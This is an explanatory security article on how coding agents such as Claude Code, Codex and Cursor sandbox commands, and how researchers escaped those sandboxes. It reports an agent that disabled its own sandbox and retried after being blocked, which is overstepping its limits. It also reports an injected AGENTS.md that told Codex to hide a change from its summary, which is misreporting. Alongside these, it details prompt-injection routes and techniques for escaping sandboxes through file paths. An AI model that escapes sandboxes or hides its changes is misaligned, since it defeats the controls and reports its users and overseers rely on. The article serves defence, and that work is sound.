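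Bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, gives a command its own view of the file system. Linux allows a process to have a private set of mounts, which Bubblewrap assembles before the command starts. It can mount the system's libraries read-only and the project with write access, and it can cover a forbidden directory with an empty one. A command that tries to write to a read-only location gets a read-only file system error, and one that looks inside a covered directory finds it empty.

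A mount needs an existing file or directory to attach to, so it's awkward to block a file that doesn't exist yet. Claude Code puts an empty, read-only placeholder at the path while the command runs. If someone kills the session before cleanup, the placeholder remains and can prevent Claude Code from saving its own settings later. Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime. Its Linux version builds its list of denied paths once, at launch, so it doesn't cover protected files in a repository that the agent clones afterward. The macOS version does cover them, because it checks each write against the rules as it happens.

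Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself. The process lists directories and what it may do below each one, then has the kernel enforce the list. The process can't lift the restriction afterwards, and its child processes inherit it. Landlock rules only grant access, so a harness that allows a whole project needs a second mechanism to block the .env file inside it.

Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp, which filters the requests a process makes to the kernel. Seccomp can block a whole kind of request, but it can't determine which file a path refers to, so it can't replace the file rules. Codex pairs seccomp with bubblewrap, according to Vaughan.

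A sandboxed command may also use an unrestricted program to do what the sandbox forbids. Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, and Docker, which runs programs in containers, receives requests through one. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code can block Unix sockets with an optional seccomp filter, which a developer may have to install separately. On macOS, the sandbox blocks the messages that applications use to control each other, because a command could use them to launch programs outside the sandbox.

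### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Plaskett found in May 2026 that Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default and relied on its permission rules, while Cursor's desktop editor on macOS turned its sandbox on automatically. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October. A March copy of OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes an operating-system sandbox as the local default. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July, adds that its permission profiles work on native Windows, macOS and Linux. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows.

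| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on | no (Oct 2026) | yes (Mar 2026) | yes, in the desktop editor on macOS (May 2026) |
| What commands can read | the whole computer, except certain directories (Oct 2026) | "typically" the workspace, according to OpenAI (Mar 2026); users report reads outside it (by Mar 2026) | the workspace, except files hidden by .cursorignore (Jul 2026); a separate setting governs wider reads (Aug 2026) |
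| Where commands can write | the workspace, directories the user has added, and a temporary directory (Oct 2026) | the workspace (Jun 2026) | the workspace and temporary directories (Jul 2026) |
| Tools covered | shell commands and the processes they start (Oct 2026) | local commands (Jul 2026) | terminal commands (Aug 2026) |
| If the sandbox can't start, or blocks a command | can't start: runs commands without it; blocks: may retry outside it (Oct 2026) | blocks: asks the user (Jun 2026) | blocks: asks the user (May 2026) |

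All three also protect certain settings files inside the workspace from writes.

Even with its sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands without one if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit at start-up instead. On Linux, the package may be missing because bubblewrap has to be installed separately. Ubuntu 24.04 and later also prevent bubblewrap from creating the private view it needs until somebody adds a security profile for it. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by having the agent try to create a file in the home directory. The same test works for any product, but it checks only writes.

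Claude Code's model can also request to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In the ordinary mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, there is no prompt. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so if Dana allowed all npm commands to avoid prompts, she also allowed them to be retried outside the sandbox.

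Developers can turn the retry off with `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. Before version 2.1.285, though, a project's settings file could override the user's setting and turn the retry back on.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes an attack on Cursor by researchers at Forever Security, who made a web page with a button labelled "Start setup" and a hidden command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, which took one keypress to approve. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the page told it to. The command only opened a calculator, and the attack didn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after the report.

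Some programs can't work in a sandbox, so vendors need a way to run them outside it, which is dangerous if it allows too much. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of excluding `docker compose`, which takes its instructions from a file in the project. The agent can edit that file inside the sandbox, then run the excluded command, which carries out the new instructions outside the sandbox.

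### Narrow writes and wide reads

Claude Code's October 2026 documentation says that the default for reads still allows access to credential files and that there is no built-in list of credentials to deny. Its description of this default no longer mentions SSH and AWS keys, which Anthropic's June version named. The documentation also describes a setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that removes access to the home directory and other places with user files.

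A sandbox may leave reads open for practical reasons. Compilers and interpreters load libraries from many places on the disk, and developers often install language tools in their home directories. A command usually still works if it can't write outside the project, but it fails immediately if it can't read its libraries. Such failures could lead developers to turn the sandbox off, so vendors have good reason to avoid them.

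The network limit is meant to make up for this. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that blocks connections to unapproved sites. If a malicious library reads Dana's SSH key, it may be unable to send the key anywhere.

A sandboxed command that can read a key can also print it, and the harness adds the output to the conversation. The model then has the key and can use tools that the sandbox doesn't cover. One is WebFetch, which retrieves web pages and isn't restricted to the sandbox's list of approved sites. If a prompt injection causes the model to include the key in a web address, only the permission rules for WebFetch can stop the request. Data can also leak through approved sites, and Anthropic warns against allowing broad ones such as github.com, where anyone can have an account.

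In March, OpenAI described the Codex sandbox as limiting what the agent can touch, "typically to the current workspace". The complaints that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that "touch" probably refers mainly to changes, not reads. A developer who needs to stop Codex from reading a directory should therefore set up a profile with an explicit rule for reads.

Cursor's `readBoundary` setting limits which files commands can read. Cursor's August documentation says that a team administrator can set it to "workspace" for everyone, which suggests that commands may otherwise read more widely. It also says that a repository's value for `readBoundary` replaces the user's own. As written, this means that a user could choose a strict boundary for all their work and lose it by opening a project with looser settings. A repository can't loosen a boundary set by an administrator.

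### Built-in tools outside the sandbox

If a user adds ~/.ssh to `denyRead` in Claude Code's sandbox settings, shell commands can no longer read the keys there, but the built-in Read tool still can, because it runs in the harness and follows permission rules instead. Anthropic confirmed in October that `denyRead` doesn't stop the Read tool. As of 19 November, its guide to sandbox environments still listed built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks as running directly on the user's machine.

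The June documentation was easier to misread because it said the restrictions applied to all commands, "not just Claude's file tools", which implies that they applied to the file tools too.

A permission rule that denies reads covers more, because Claude Code adds these rules to the sandbox policy:

| Limit on reading ~/.ssh | Read tool | Sandboxed command | MCP server or hook |
|---|---|---|---|
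| `denyRead` in the sandbox settings | no effect | applies | no effect |
| Permission rule denying reads | applies | applies | no effect |
| Sandbox around all of Claude Code | applies | applies | applies |

The permission rule is therefore the better choice for a file that nobody should read, but it stops scripts only when the sandbox is on. If a command runs outside the sandbox, the harness can only check the command's text for the filename.

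Sandbox settings and permission rules use different path syntax, so copying an entry from one to the other can go wrong. In the sandbox settings, /data/keys is an absolute path. In a permission rule, a single leading slash means the project directory, so the same entry refers to data/keys inside the project and leaves the real directory unprotected. An absolute path in a permission rule needs two leading slashes. Relative paths can also change meaning between settings files, because a dot stands for the project in a project's settings file but for ~/.claude in the user's.

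The harness runs the file tools itself, and it can't easily give up access to the rest of the disk because it must maintain its own settings, transcripts and network connection. This leaves two sets of limits that have to match, one for the file tools and one for sandboxed commands. When they don't match, one part can exploit the other, as when a sandboxed command creates a link and the file tool follows it.

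Anthropic's sandbox runtime can enclose the entire Claude Code process, so the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap policy governs commands, file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The developer has to let the process write to its own configuration directory and reach Anthropic's servers, which makes the policy looser than one for a single command. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview. If the default settings file is missing, the runtime starts with a restrictive built-in policy, so a successful start doesn't prove it loaded the developer's rules. Containers and virtual machines also enclose the whole process.

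### A directory name read as a pattern

The kernel enforces the policy it receives, but the harness has to write that policy from file paths. Sood's *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS* describes a case in which Claude Code misread a path. CodeAnt's researchers found that a sandboxed command could write in a neighbouring project if the current workspace's name contained certain characters.

Claude Code's sandbox settings accept patterns in which two asterisks stand for any series of characters. macOS also permits asterisks in directory names. To allow writes in the workspace, Claude Code correctly resolved it to its real path, but then passed the path to a function that looked for pattern characters. If Dana's workspace was `/work/demo**`, the function treated the asterisks as a pattern, and the resulting rule also allowed writes in `/work/demo-private`. The prefix error in earlier path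 checks had a similar effect, but here the error was in the operating system's own rules.

A second rule should have prevented serious harm by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, which can contain hooks. But Claude Code generated this deny rule from the same path, with the same mistake. If the directory's name also contained the name of Claude Code's settings folder, both patterns matched that part of the name to the neighbour's settings folder. The deny rule then required another settings folder further along the path. There wasn't one, so only the allow rule matched.

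CodeAnt tested four workspace names. The first three tests used the same command and the same target, and the fourth aimed at a neighbour with an unrelated name:

| Name of the workspace | Allow rule reached the neighbour | Deny rule covered its settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | no | no | macOS refused to create a folder there |
| Ordinary name plus two asterisks | yes | yes | command created the folder but not the settings file |
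| Same, with the settings folder's name | yes | no | command wrote the settings file, and its hook ran later |
| Only asterisks and the settings folder's name | yes | no | same result, in a neighbour with an unrelated name |

The second case is the most informative because it shows that the command was in a working sandbox and that the deny rule could stop it. The later successes therefore came from the altered pattern, not from a missing protection. When CodeAnt next started Claude Code in the neighbouring project, the hook ran outside the sandbox before the model had produced any output. The researchers had disabled the shell tool for that session and supplied no login.

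The conditions are narrow. The user must have turned on the sandbox with automatic approval and trusted both projects, which had to be in the same parent directory. Few people put asterisks in a directory name, and Git doesn't give a directory such a name when it clones a repository. An attacker could supply a directory with such a name in an archive, though, because the standard macOS tools keep the stored names when they extract it.

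CodeAnt confirmed the flaw in versions 2.1.214 and 2.1.215 on a Mac and reported it on 18 July 2026. Anthropic reproduced it within two days, rated it 7.7 out of 10 and paid a reward on 4 August. Sood does not name a version that fixes the flaw.

The fix is to separate literal paths from patterns as soon as the program receives them. Claude Code stored the workspace path as ordinary text, which did not record that it was one real directory rather than a pattern. If literal paths and patterns had separate types, as in the typed paths of ELBA, the function that converts patterns could not accept a directory by mistake. Seatbelt has a rule that covers a directory and everything below it without a pattern, and CodeAnt recommends using it for the workspace and the protected files.

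### Who chooses the directory and the settings

A harness can also generate an accurate policy for the wrong directory. Claude Code allows writes in the current working directory, and a Codex command call includes the directory to run in. If a harness used such a field to decide where the command may write, the model could name /home/dana and gain write access to Dana's whole home directory. To prevent this, the harness has to fix the allowed directory when the user starts the session. A later call may choose where to run a command, but that choice must not widen the policy.

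Settings files raise the same problem because some of them come with the project. Unless an administrator requires the sandbox, a repository's settings for Claude Code can loosen it, for example by excluding commands. Anthropic has blocked some of these changes. For example, a project can't turn off file isolation, because Claude Code accepts that setting only from the user, an administrator or the command line. If an administrator requires the sandbox, versions 2.1.285 and later ignore any repository settings that would loosen it.

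Cursor generates its Seatbelt policy from workspace settings, administrator settings and .cursorignore, a project file that lists what the agent shouldn't see. An error in converting this text into rules may go unnoticed in normal use, because nothing fails when a rule allows too much. CodeAnt therefore recommends tests in real directories with awkward names. A vendor could automate these tests, with each one trying to write just outside the workspace and checking that the sandbox blocks it.

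### Preview panes and embedded browsers

Many coding agents come in desktop applications with a small built-in browser that can display a web page or an HTML file from the project. The shell sandbox doesn't apply to this browser because it isn't a shell command. In 2026, researchers found several such browsers that let a file in the project read files all over the disk.

The problem is older than coding agents. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) examined add-ons for VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is built. An add-on has all the editor's permissions, so VS Code makes it display its content in a restricted panel. By default, the panel can load files only from the workspace and the add-on's own folder. Mistakes in two Microsoft add-ons still let an attacker steal any local file. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow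 Data Exfiltration* reported that OX Security had found similar flaws in add-ons that also run in Cursor and Windsurf. One of these add-ons, Live Preview, was also in the 2023 study.

Noma Labs found a flaw of this kind in Claude Code Desktop and named it SneakPeek. The application automatically displayed HTML files that the agent read or edited. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains that it loaded files under 256 KB with a security policy that prevented scripts from running, but opened larger ones from a temporary file. For the larger files, the policy didn't stop scripts, and the filter that should have blocked access to local files wasn't active.

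In Noma's demonstration, the large file looked like a test coverage report, which lists the parts of a program that its tests have run. These reports are often long, so the file's size wouldn't seem suspicious. Once the developer asked the agent to review or edit the report, a script in it could read SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens and send them to a server without a further prompt.

According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Anthropic first blocked the direct way of reading files, but Noma got around this block with a web worker, a script that a web page runs in the background. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it fully in version 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360 dates the correction to August 2026.

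Forever Security examined the browsers in Claude Desktop, Codex, VS Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Help Net Security reports that in Claude Desktop, Codex and VS Code, a single HTML file could read the rest of the disk. The attack began with a project whose README told the agent how to set it up. The agent offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicked it. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted the page to the project's folder but didn't apply the check to web workers. Codex had no such check. On Forever's own machine, the file collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens. A different flaw in Copilot let a page display a false address above a fake login form.

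The vendors responded differently:

| Product | Response to Forever | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic declined the report of 23 July | not among the flaws listed as open |
| VS Code | Microsoft declined the report | no fix |
| Codex | no reply from OpenAI to the report of 27 July | no fix |
| Cursor | no reply to the report of 10 September | fixed on 1 October |
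| GitHub Copilot | GitHub acted before Forever had filed a report | fixed on 13 October |

Anthropic and Microsoft pointed to the prompt that asks whether a developer trusts a project. Gal Weizman of Forever answered that everyone accepts the prompt because the agent is unusable otherwise. Anthropic's position is also hard to reconcile with its acceptance of Noma's SneakPeek report, filed one day after Forever's, because that attack too relied on a hostile file in a project the developer had opened.

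The argument from trust is stronger for VS Code than for an agent with a sandbox. Code in a trusted VS Code project can normally run with all the developer's permissions, so a hostile HTML file adds little risk. Codex, however, turns off the network by default for the commands the agent runs. A hostile test script there might read Dana's SSH key, but it couldn't send the key anywhere. An HTML file from the same project could do both after one click, even though trusting a project can't reasonably mean giving its documents more access than its programs.

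To fix a preview, the application has to apply the same check to every file request, whether it comes from the page, a worker or a temporary copy. SneakPeek's size threshold and Forever's workers each created a route that the existing check didn't cover. The file server had a similar gap, because its search tool followed links that its read tool refused. Running the browser component in a process that can open only the project's files would be safer, since the kernel would refuse requests for any other file, even if the application failed to check them.

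Weizman advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to list the projects each machine trusts and inspect the HTML files in those projects. Dana can also open these files in an ordinary browser, which doesn't let one local file read others.

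## Why do lists of write-protected files fail?

Lists of write-protected files fail because they protect particular names. An agent may be able to change a listed file under another name, replace the directory that contains it, create it before the protection applies, or change an equally dangerous file that nobody listed. Vendors need these lists because a coding agent has to edit its workspace, but changes to a few files there can cause programs to run outside the sandbox.

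### Project files that start programs

Many programs read instructions from the project directory. If a sandboxed command changes those instructions, a program outside the sandbox may later carry them out with all of Dana's permissions.

| File | What it can start | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings | hooks and MCP servers | usually when the next session starts |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | the editor's build and test commands | when the developer runs a task, or when she opens the project if the task is set to start then |
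| Scripts in `.git/hooks` | the scripts themselves | at set points, such as before a commit |
| `.git/config` | a program that tells Git which files have changed | when Git next looks for changes |

Dana may not have to run Git herself for the last of these, because editors based on VS Code launch the program immediately, according to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman. Agent settings can also do harm without launching a program, because a new permission rule can allow shell commands that would otherwise need the user's approval.

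NVIDIA lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, as a mandatory control. Plaskett found that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all try to do this. The harness checks the paths its own tools write to, and the sandbox, if it is on, blocks writes to these files inside the otherwise writable workspace.

### How Cursor's list works

Plaskett printed the entries that Cursor's desktop editor generated for a test project on macOS. These are some of them, in their original order:

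```
**/.cursor/*.json
**/.cursor/**/*.json
!**/.cursor/rules/**
**/.claude/*.json
**/.vscode/**
**/*.code-workspace
**/.cursor/**/mcp.json
**/.git/hooks/**
**/.git/config
```

In such patterns, one asterisk matches any characters within a name, two asterisks match any number of directories, and an exclamation mark makes an exception. The first entry therefore protects /work/app/.cursor/mcp.json, and the fifth protects /work/app/packages/web/.vscode/tasks.json. No entry matches /work/app/src/settings.json, so a sandboxed command can write to it.

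The order of the entries probably matters. The second entry protects a file named mcp.json in .cursor/rules, the third removes that protection, and the seventh restores it. This makes sense if the last matching entry applies, as in a .gitignore file.

Cursor exempts rules, commands, skills and agent definitions from write protection. Developers often ask an agent to edit these files, which mostly contain text for the model. The exemption lets a sandboxed command rewrite the agent's standing instructions, but not the settings that start its MCP servers.

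The list also protects Claude Code's settings, since a developer may use both agents in one project. But none of the entries Plaskett printed covers .codex, the directory where Codex keeps its project settings. Each vendor has to keep its list up to date with the files of every other program its users might run.

### One file with several names

A harness often compares a path with its protected list as text. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman show a function that tests whether a path ends in "/.cursor/mcp.json" or one of two similar strings. Most products, they found, handle simple variations such as extra dots, but other spellings can lead to the same file without matching:

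| Variation | Why it leads to the same file |
|---|---|
| `McP.JsOn` instead of `mcp.json` | macOS and Windows normally ignore letter case in filenames |
| `AGENT~1` instead of `.agent` | Windows can give files a second, short name for compatibility with old DOS programs |
| A suffix that names a data stream | Windows files can hold several streams of data, and one suffix refers to the file's ordinary contents |
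| Backslashes instead of slashes | Windows accepts both between directory names |

Plaskett lists two Cursor advisories on such flaws, one about backslashes and the other about peculiarities of NTFS, the usual Windows file system.

A failed match is more dangerous in a blocklist than in an allowlist, where it only blocks ordinary work. When a harness doesn't recognise McP.JsOn as a protected file, it allows the write, and nothing appears to be wrong.

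Converting both paths to lower case before comparing them fixes only the problem in the first row of the table. Canonicalisation may not fix even that problem, because JavaScript's fs.realpath leaves letter case as written. A more reliable test is to compare the disk and the file number, which the operating system makes unique for each file on a disk. If both match, the two paths lead to the same file. This test works however the paths are spelled, and it also detects hard links.

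The harness has to look up the protected file's ID number for every check, because many programs save a file by replacing it with a new one that has a different number. It should open the requested file without changing it, compare the numbers, then write through the same handle, so that another file can't be swapped in between the check and the write. This comparison works only if both files exist. If the protected file is missing, the harness can compare the ID numbers of the parent directories, but it still has to compare the file names as text, following the file system's rules for letter case and short names.

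### Replacing the directory around a file

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe sandbox policies on macOS that allowed writes throughout the workspace but denied them for the agent's settings file. Suppose the protected file is .agent/settings.json, and the .agent directory doesn't exist yet:

| Operation by a sandboxed command | Result |
|---|---|
| Write to `.agent/settings.json` | macOS refuses, because the rule names this file |
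| Write to `drafts/settings.json` | macOS allows it, because this is an ordinary project file |
| Rename `drafts` to `.agent` | macOS allows it, because the rule names the file and not the directory |

The command has now put its own text at the protected path without writing to that path. Comparing file numbers wouldn't help, because the new settings file was an ordinary file with its own number when the command wrote it, and it moved to the protected path only when the command renamed its directory.

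Claude Code's checks on shell commands had a similar gap. When a user let the agent edit files freely, the harness also approved simple commands for moving and copying files within the workspace. It refused to move a file directly onto the agent's settings, but it allowed the agent to move the whole settings directory. The agent could then edit the settings file at its new path and move the directory back. The harness also missed some destinations written with a variable or wildcard, because the protected name didn't appear in the command.

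To close the gap, a rule has to cover the directory itself as well as its contents, so that a command can't create, rename or replace the directory. If the rule names a single path deeper in the project, such as packages/web/.agent, it also has to prevent commands from renaming packages and web. Otherwise a command could copy web elsewhere, put its own settings in the copy, and swap the two directories.

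Protecting whole directories blocks some ordinary work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, explains that Codex keeps .git read-only by default. Git has to write there to record a commit, so a command can't commit inside the sandbox. Cursor's list protects only a few parts of .git, including the hooks and the configuration file, so commands can still commit. But Cursor's developers have to identify every file in .git that can start a program.

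### A file that is missing when the sandbox starts

Claude Code reads a project's settings, including its hooks, from .claude/settings.json. In January 2026, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, reported that the Linux sandbox protected this file only if it already existed. In simplified form, the harness prepared the sandbox like this:

```
for each file in protected_files:
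    if file exists:
        mount it read-only
```

Most projects don't have this file, because Claude Code creates it only when somebody saves project settings. The directory that would hold it was writable, so a sandboxed command could create the file and add a hook to it. Claude Code would then run that hook outside the sandbox the next time it started.

The public records agree with this account. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) attributes the flaw to Claude Code not protecting the file if it did not exist at start-up, and rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) adds that Claude Code protected a second settings file, settings.local.json, in the same directory. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, Anthropic deployed the fix 16 days after the report. An assessment added to MITRE's record on 6 February listed no known exploitation.

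They recommended that the harness protect every listed path, whether or not a file exists there:

```
for each file in protected_files:
    if file does not exist:
        mount an empty read-only placeholder there
    else:
        mount it read-only
```

Claude Code now uses such placeholders. Kalendarov and colleagues also suggested making the whole .claude directory read-only except for specific subdirectories, which would protect any settings file Anthropic adds later.

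The same researchers reported that Codex's file-editing tool could create a missing .codex directory without asking the user. Settings in that directory can turn off the sandbox or name a command that Codex runs outside it after each turn. OpenAI closed the report as "informational" after eight days, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file required approval. The researchers replied that their demonstration had created the file with no approval prompt, and that prompt injection was only one way to trigger the flaw. OpenAI had not responded by the time the researchers published in April.

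OpenAI's November article lists .codex and .git among the directories that Codex keeps read-only by default. This default addresses the reported problem only if it also applies when the directory doesn't exist.

A harness can also fail to apply a correct list. According to the security company Aikido, Codex versions before 0.81.0 turned on Landlock without first setting up the read-only mounts for paths such as .git. Landlock alone could not protect .git in a writable project.

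Rules that allow access can also fail at start-up. Before each command, Claude Code resolved the allowed paths and built a new sandbox policy. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that a sandboxed command could put a link to the root directory at the path of an allowed temporary directory. For the next command, Claude Code followed the link and allowed writes to the whole disk. A harness can prevent this by creating the directory itself and resolving its path once, before any command runs.

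### A dangerous file that nobody listed

Elad Meged of Novee Security examined Codex in automated workflows, where agents respond to bug reports on GitHub without a person checking each step. Codex's sandbox had a list of protected paths, but according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, the list depended on assumptions about which files needed protection. AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for the agent, remained writable.

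This matters when several stages of a workflow share a workspace. An attacker's text in a bug report may persuade the agent in one stage to change AGENTS.md. The agent in the next stage then reads the file as trusted instructions and may have permissions that the first agent lacked. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Novee's researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

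OpenAI had taken a different view of an earlier report, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file that told Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this did not add significantly to the risk of using a compromised library. That is reasonable for a single session, since the library could already run code there. But in Novee's case, the attacker only needed to place text in a bug report, and the file carried that text into a stage with different permissions.

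Adding AGENTS.md to the list would protect it from sandboxed commands, but developers often want the agent to update its own instructions. Cursor leaves similar files writable. A harness could instead require the user's approval before loading instructions that have changed since the last approval, but in an unattended workflow nobody is available to approve them.

No list could include every file that might run outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. Many projects keep their own copy in `node_modules`, a directory that Git usually ignores. If the agent changes that copy, the change may not appear in the developer's list of modified files. If her editor runs Prettier whenever she saves, the altered code runs with all her permissions.

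The project's source code poses the same risk. Dana asked the agent to change it, and she will probably run it in her own terminal. Protecting everything she might run would prevent the agent from doing its job, so the list can cover only files the agent rarely needs to edit. A list of credential files has a related problem, because it misses files with names its author didn't foresee.

### Keeping settings where the agent cannot change them

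Vendors can avoid some of these failures by storing settings outside the workspace. If Claude Code read hooks only from Dana's home directory, a sandboxed command that could write only in the project could not add a hook, whatever it named the file. But teams often share settings through the repository, and they would lose that convenience.

Keeping settings outside the project directory protects them only if the sandbox excludes that location. Kalendarov and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's container included the user's ~/.gemini directory with write access. Code in the container could change the settings there, and Gemini would load them the next time it started in any project. This was worse than a planted project setting, which affects only one project. Google acknowledged the report in January, but the researchers had seen no fix by 7 April.

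GitLab keeps its agent's configuration in the repository but reads it only from the default branch, which normally contains the team's accepted code. An agent can edit the file on another branch, but the change has no effect until somebody merges it. This works well for agents that run on a server. On Dana's laptop, the agent and the editor use the files as they are on disk, so a harness would need its own record of which settings she has approved.

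Similarly, Kalendarov and colleagues propose that before loading hooks, the harness would check whether the settings had changed and reject any that a sandboxed session had created or modified. Meged argues more generally that programs should recheck whether a file is trusted when they use it, instead of relying on an earlier decision. A harness can do this for the settings it reads itself, but not for those that Git or the editor reads.

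### Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's counts

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman counted the flaws they had reported to vendors in three categories:

| Category | Reports | Products | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-system access | 43 | 15 | 9 |
| Command injection | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Sandbox escapes | 13 | 5 | 1 |

Command injection here means that a harness approved a shell command without noticing a second command inside it. The figures for individual products add up to 42 file-system reports instead of 43, which would fit the researchers' overall total of "81+". The researchers also mentioned 18 CVE numbers in all, one more than the categories contain. Five of the nine in the file-system category were reserved but not yet public.

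The counts are good evidence that similar mistakes recur across companies, but like Lee and colleagues' count of affected products, they don't show how often attacks succeed. The file-system category also includes writes outside the workspace, with no separate figures for protected files.

The counts also don't show which products are safer. Cursor had eight file-system reports, Claude Code and Codex had six each, and Tabnine had one, but the researchers don't state how much time they spent on each product. CVE numbers are no better as a measure. Cursor's eight reports led to three CVE numbers, while the twelve for Claude Code and Codex led to none. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that a product with few CVE numbers probably has more than a few vulnerabilities.

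Most of the large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid a total of about $50,000 in rewards. Some vendors did not consider prompt injections that could run commands severe, and some expected users to choose between security and letting the agent work on its own.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman advise developers to run coding agents in a container or virtual machine. This keeps the agent away from the rest of the disk, unless the developer shares other directories with it. But if the developer opens the project in an editor on their own machine, the editor can still run a task or a copy of Prettier that the agent changed inside the container.

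## Which credential files does a list of forbidden names miss?

A list of forbidden names misses any credential file whose name its author did not foresee, as well as secrets in ordinary-looking files such as source code and logs. The harness checks a file's path against the list before opening the file, so the file's contents don't affect the decision. For the same reason, the list blocks harmless files whose names match.

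### How a pattern matches a file

Many of these lists use the syntax of .gitignore, the file that lists what Git should leave out of a repository. A bare name such as `.env` matches any file or directory with exactly that name, at any depth below the directory where the list applies. `*.pem` matches every name that ends in .pem. A pattern for a directory covers everything below it, whatever the files are called.

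PEM is a text format for cryptographic keys and certificates. A .pem file may hold a private key, which only its owner should have, or a certificate, which a web server sends to every visitor. The first line shows which it holds, but the harness doesn't read that line. It goes by the file's name, so it blocks the certificate and would allow a private key saved as backup.txt.

### What the vendors' lists leave out

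Anthropic's sample settings file for Claude Code denies reads of `.env`, `.env.*` and everything in a directory named `secrets`. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. According to Anthropic, deny rules don't stop a command that reads files without naming them, such as a text search of a whole directory, and Claude Code makes only a "best-effort attempt" to apply the rules to its built-in search tools. Some projects contain a `.claudeignore` file, which has no effect, and Anthropic advises moving its entries into deny rules.

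Cursor keeps its list in a project file named .cursorignore. According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, the agent can't open the listed files, but terminal commands and MCP tools may still read them. In *Excluding files from AI*, Kellermann quotes a promise on Cursor's security page to make "a best effort" to keep listed files out of AI requests, and asks whether this means there is no guarantee. A forum reply confirms that there is none.

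It is less clear which files Cursor ignores when the user has written no list. *Ignore files* says that the defaults include .env files and that Cursor keeps anything in .gitignore out of the model's context. Two forum replies contradict this. A reply in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* says that .gitignore and the default list affect only indexing for search, and that the agent can still read the files. A reply in *Dot env files are being read by the agent* says that version 2.5 deliberately emptied the default list "to fix sandboxing issues". Cursor also builds its sandbox policy from ignored files, so a default entry for .env would presumably have stopped test runners from loading their settings. A developer who wants .env on the list should add it herself, then test the entry by asking the agent to read a dummy file with that name.

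GitHub calls Copilot's list "content exclusion" and offers it only to customers on business plans. The examples in GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* include `secrets.json`, `secret*` and `*.cfg`. A change to the list can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor that is already running. GitHub warns that exclusions don't apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems. Copilot may also receive information about an excluded file indirectly, because the editor can supply the types and definitions of symbols in it.

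According to GitHub's documentation, content exclusions still didn't apply to the Copilot command-line tool or agent mode in editors in August 2026. On 2 September, GitHub extended them to the command-line tool and the Copilot app (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't cover agent mode in editors, so an administrator should test that separately.

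A list of credential files is useful to an attacker because it shows where the secrets are. Docker's file tools hide their ignore file, .agentsignore, from the agent once the file contains an active pattern.

### An invented example with twelve files

In this made-up example, Dana's list has six patterns: `.env`, `.env.*`, `*.pem`, `*.key`, `id_rsa` and `credentials`. Her computer has ten files with secrets and two harmless files with similar names. Her account can read all twelve, and the harness applies the patterns everywhere on the disk. Paths without a leading slash or tilde are in her project.

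| File | Holds a secret | Matching pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | yes | `.env` | blocked |
| `.env.production` | yes | `.env.*` | blocked |
| `env.local` | yes | none | readable |
| `terraform.tfstate` | yes | none | readable |
| `src/settings_local.py` | yes | none | readable |
| `src/analysis.ipynb` | yes | none | readable |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | yes | `credentials` | blocked |
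| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | yes | none | readable |
| `~/Downloads/prod-sa-7f3a.json` | yes | none | readable |
| `/etc/ssl/private/server.key` | yes | `*.key` | blocked |
| `.env.example` | no | `.env.*` | blocked |
| `certs/public-cert.pem` | no | `*.pem` | blocked |

The list blocks four of the ten secrets and both harmless files. It misses env.local because that name has no leading dot. The file terraform.tfstate records what Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers, has built, and it often contains database passwords in plain text. The notebook analysis.ipynb stores the output of its code along with the code, so it still contains a token that Dana once printed. The SSH key has the default name for a newer type of key than id_rsa. The file in Downloads is a key that lets a program log in to a cloud account.

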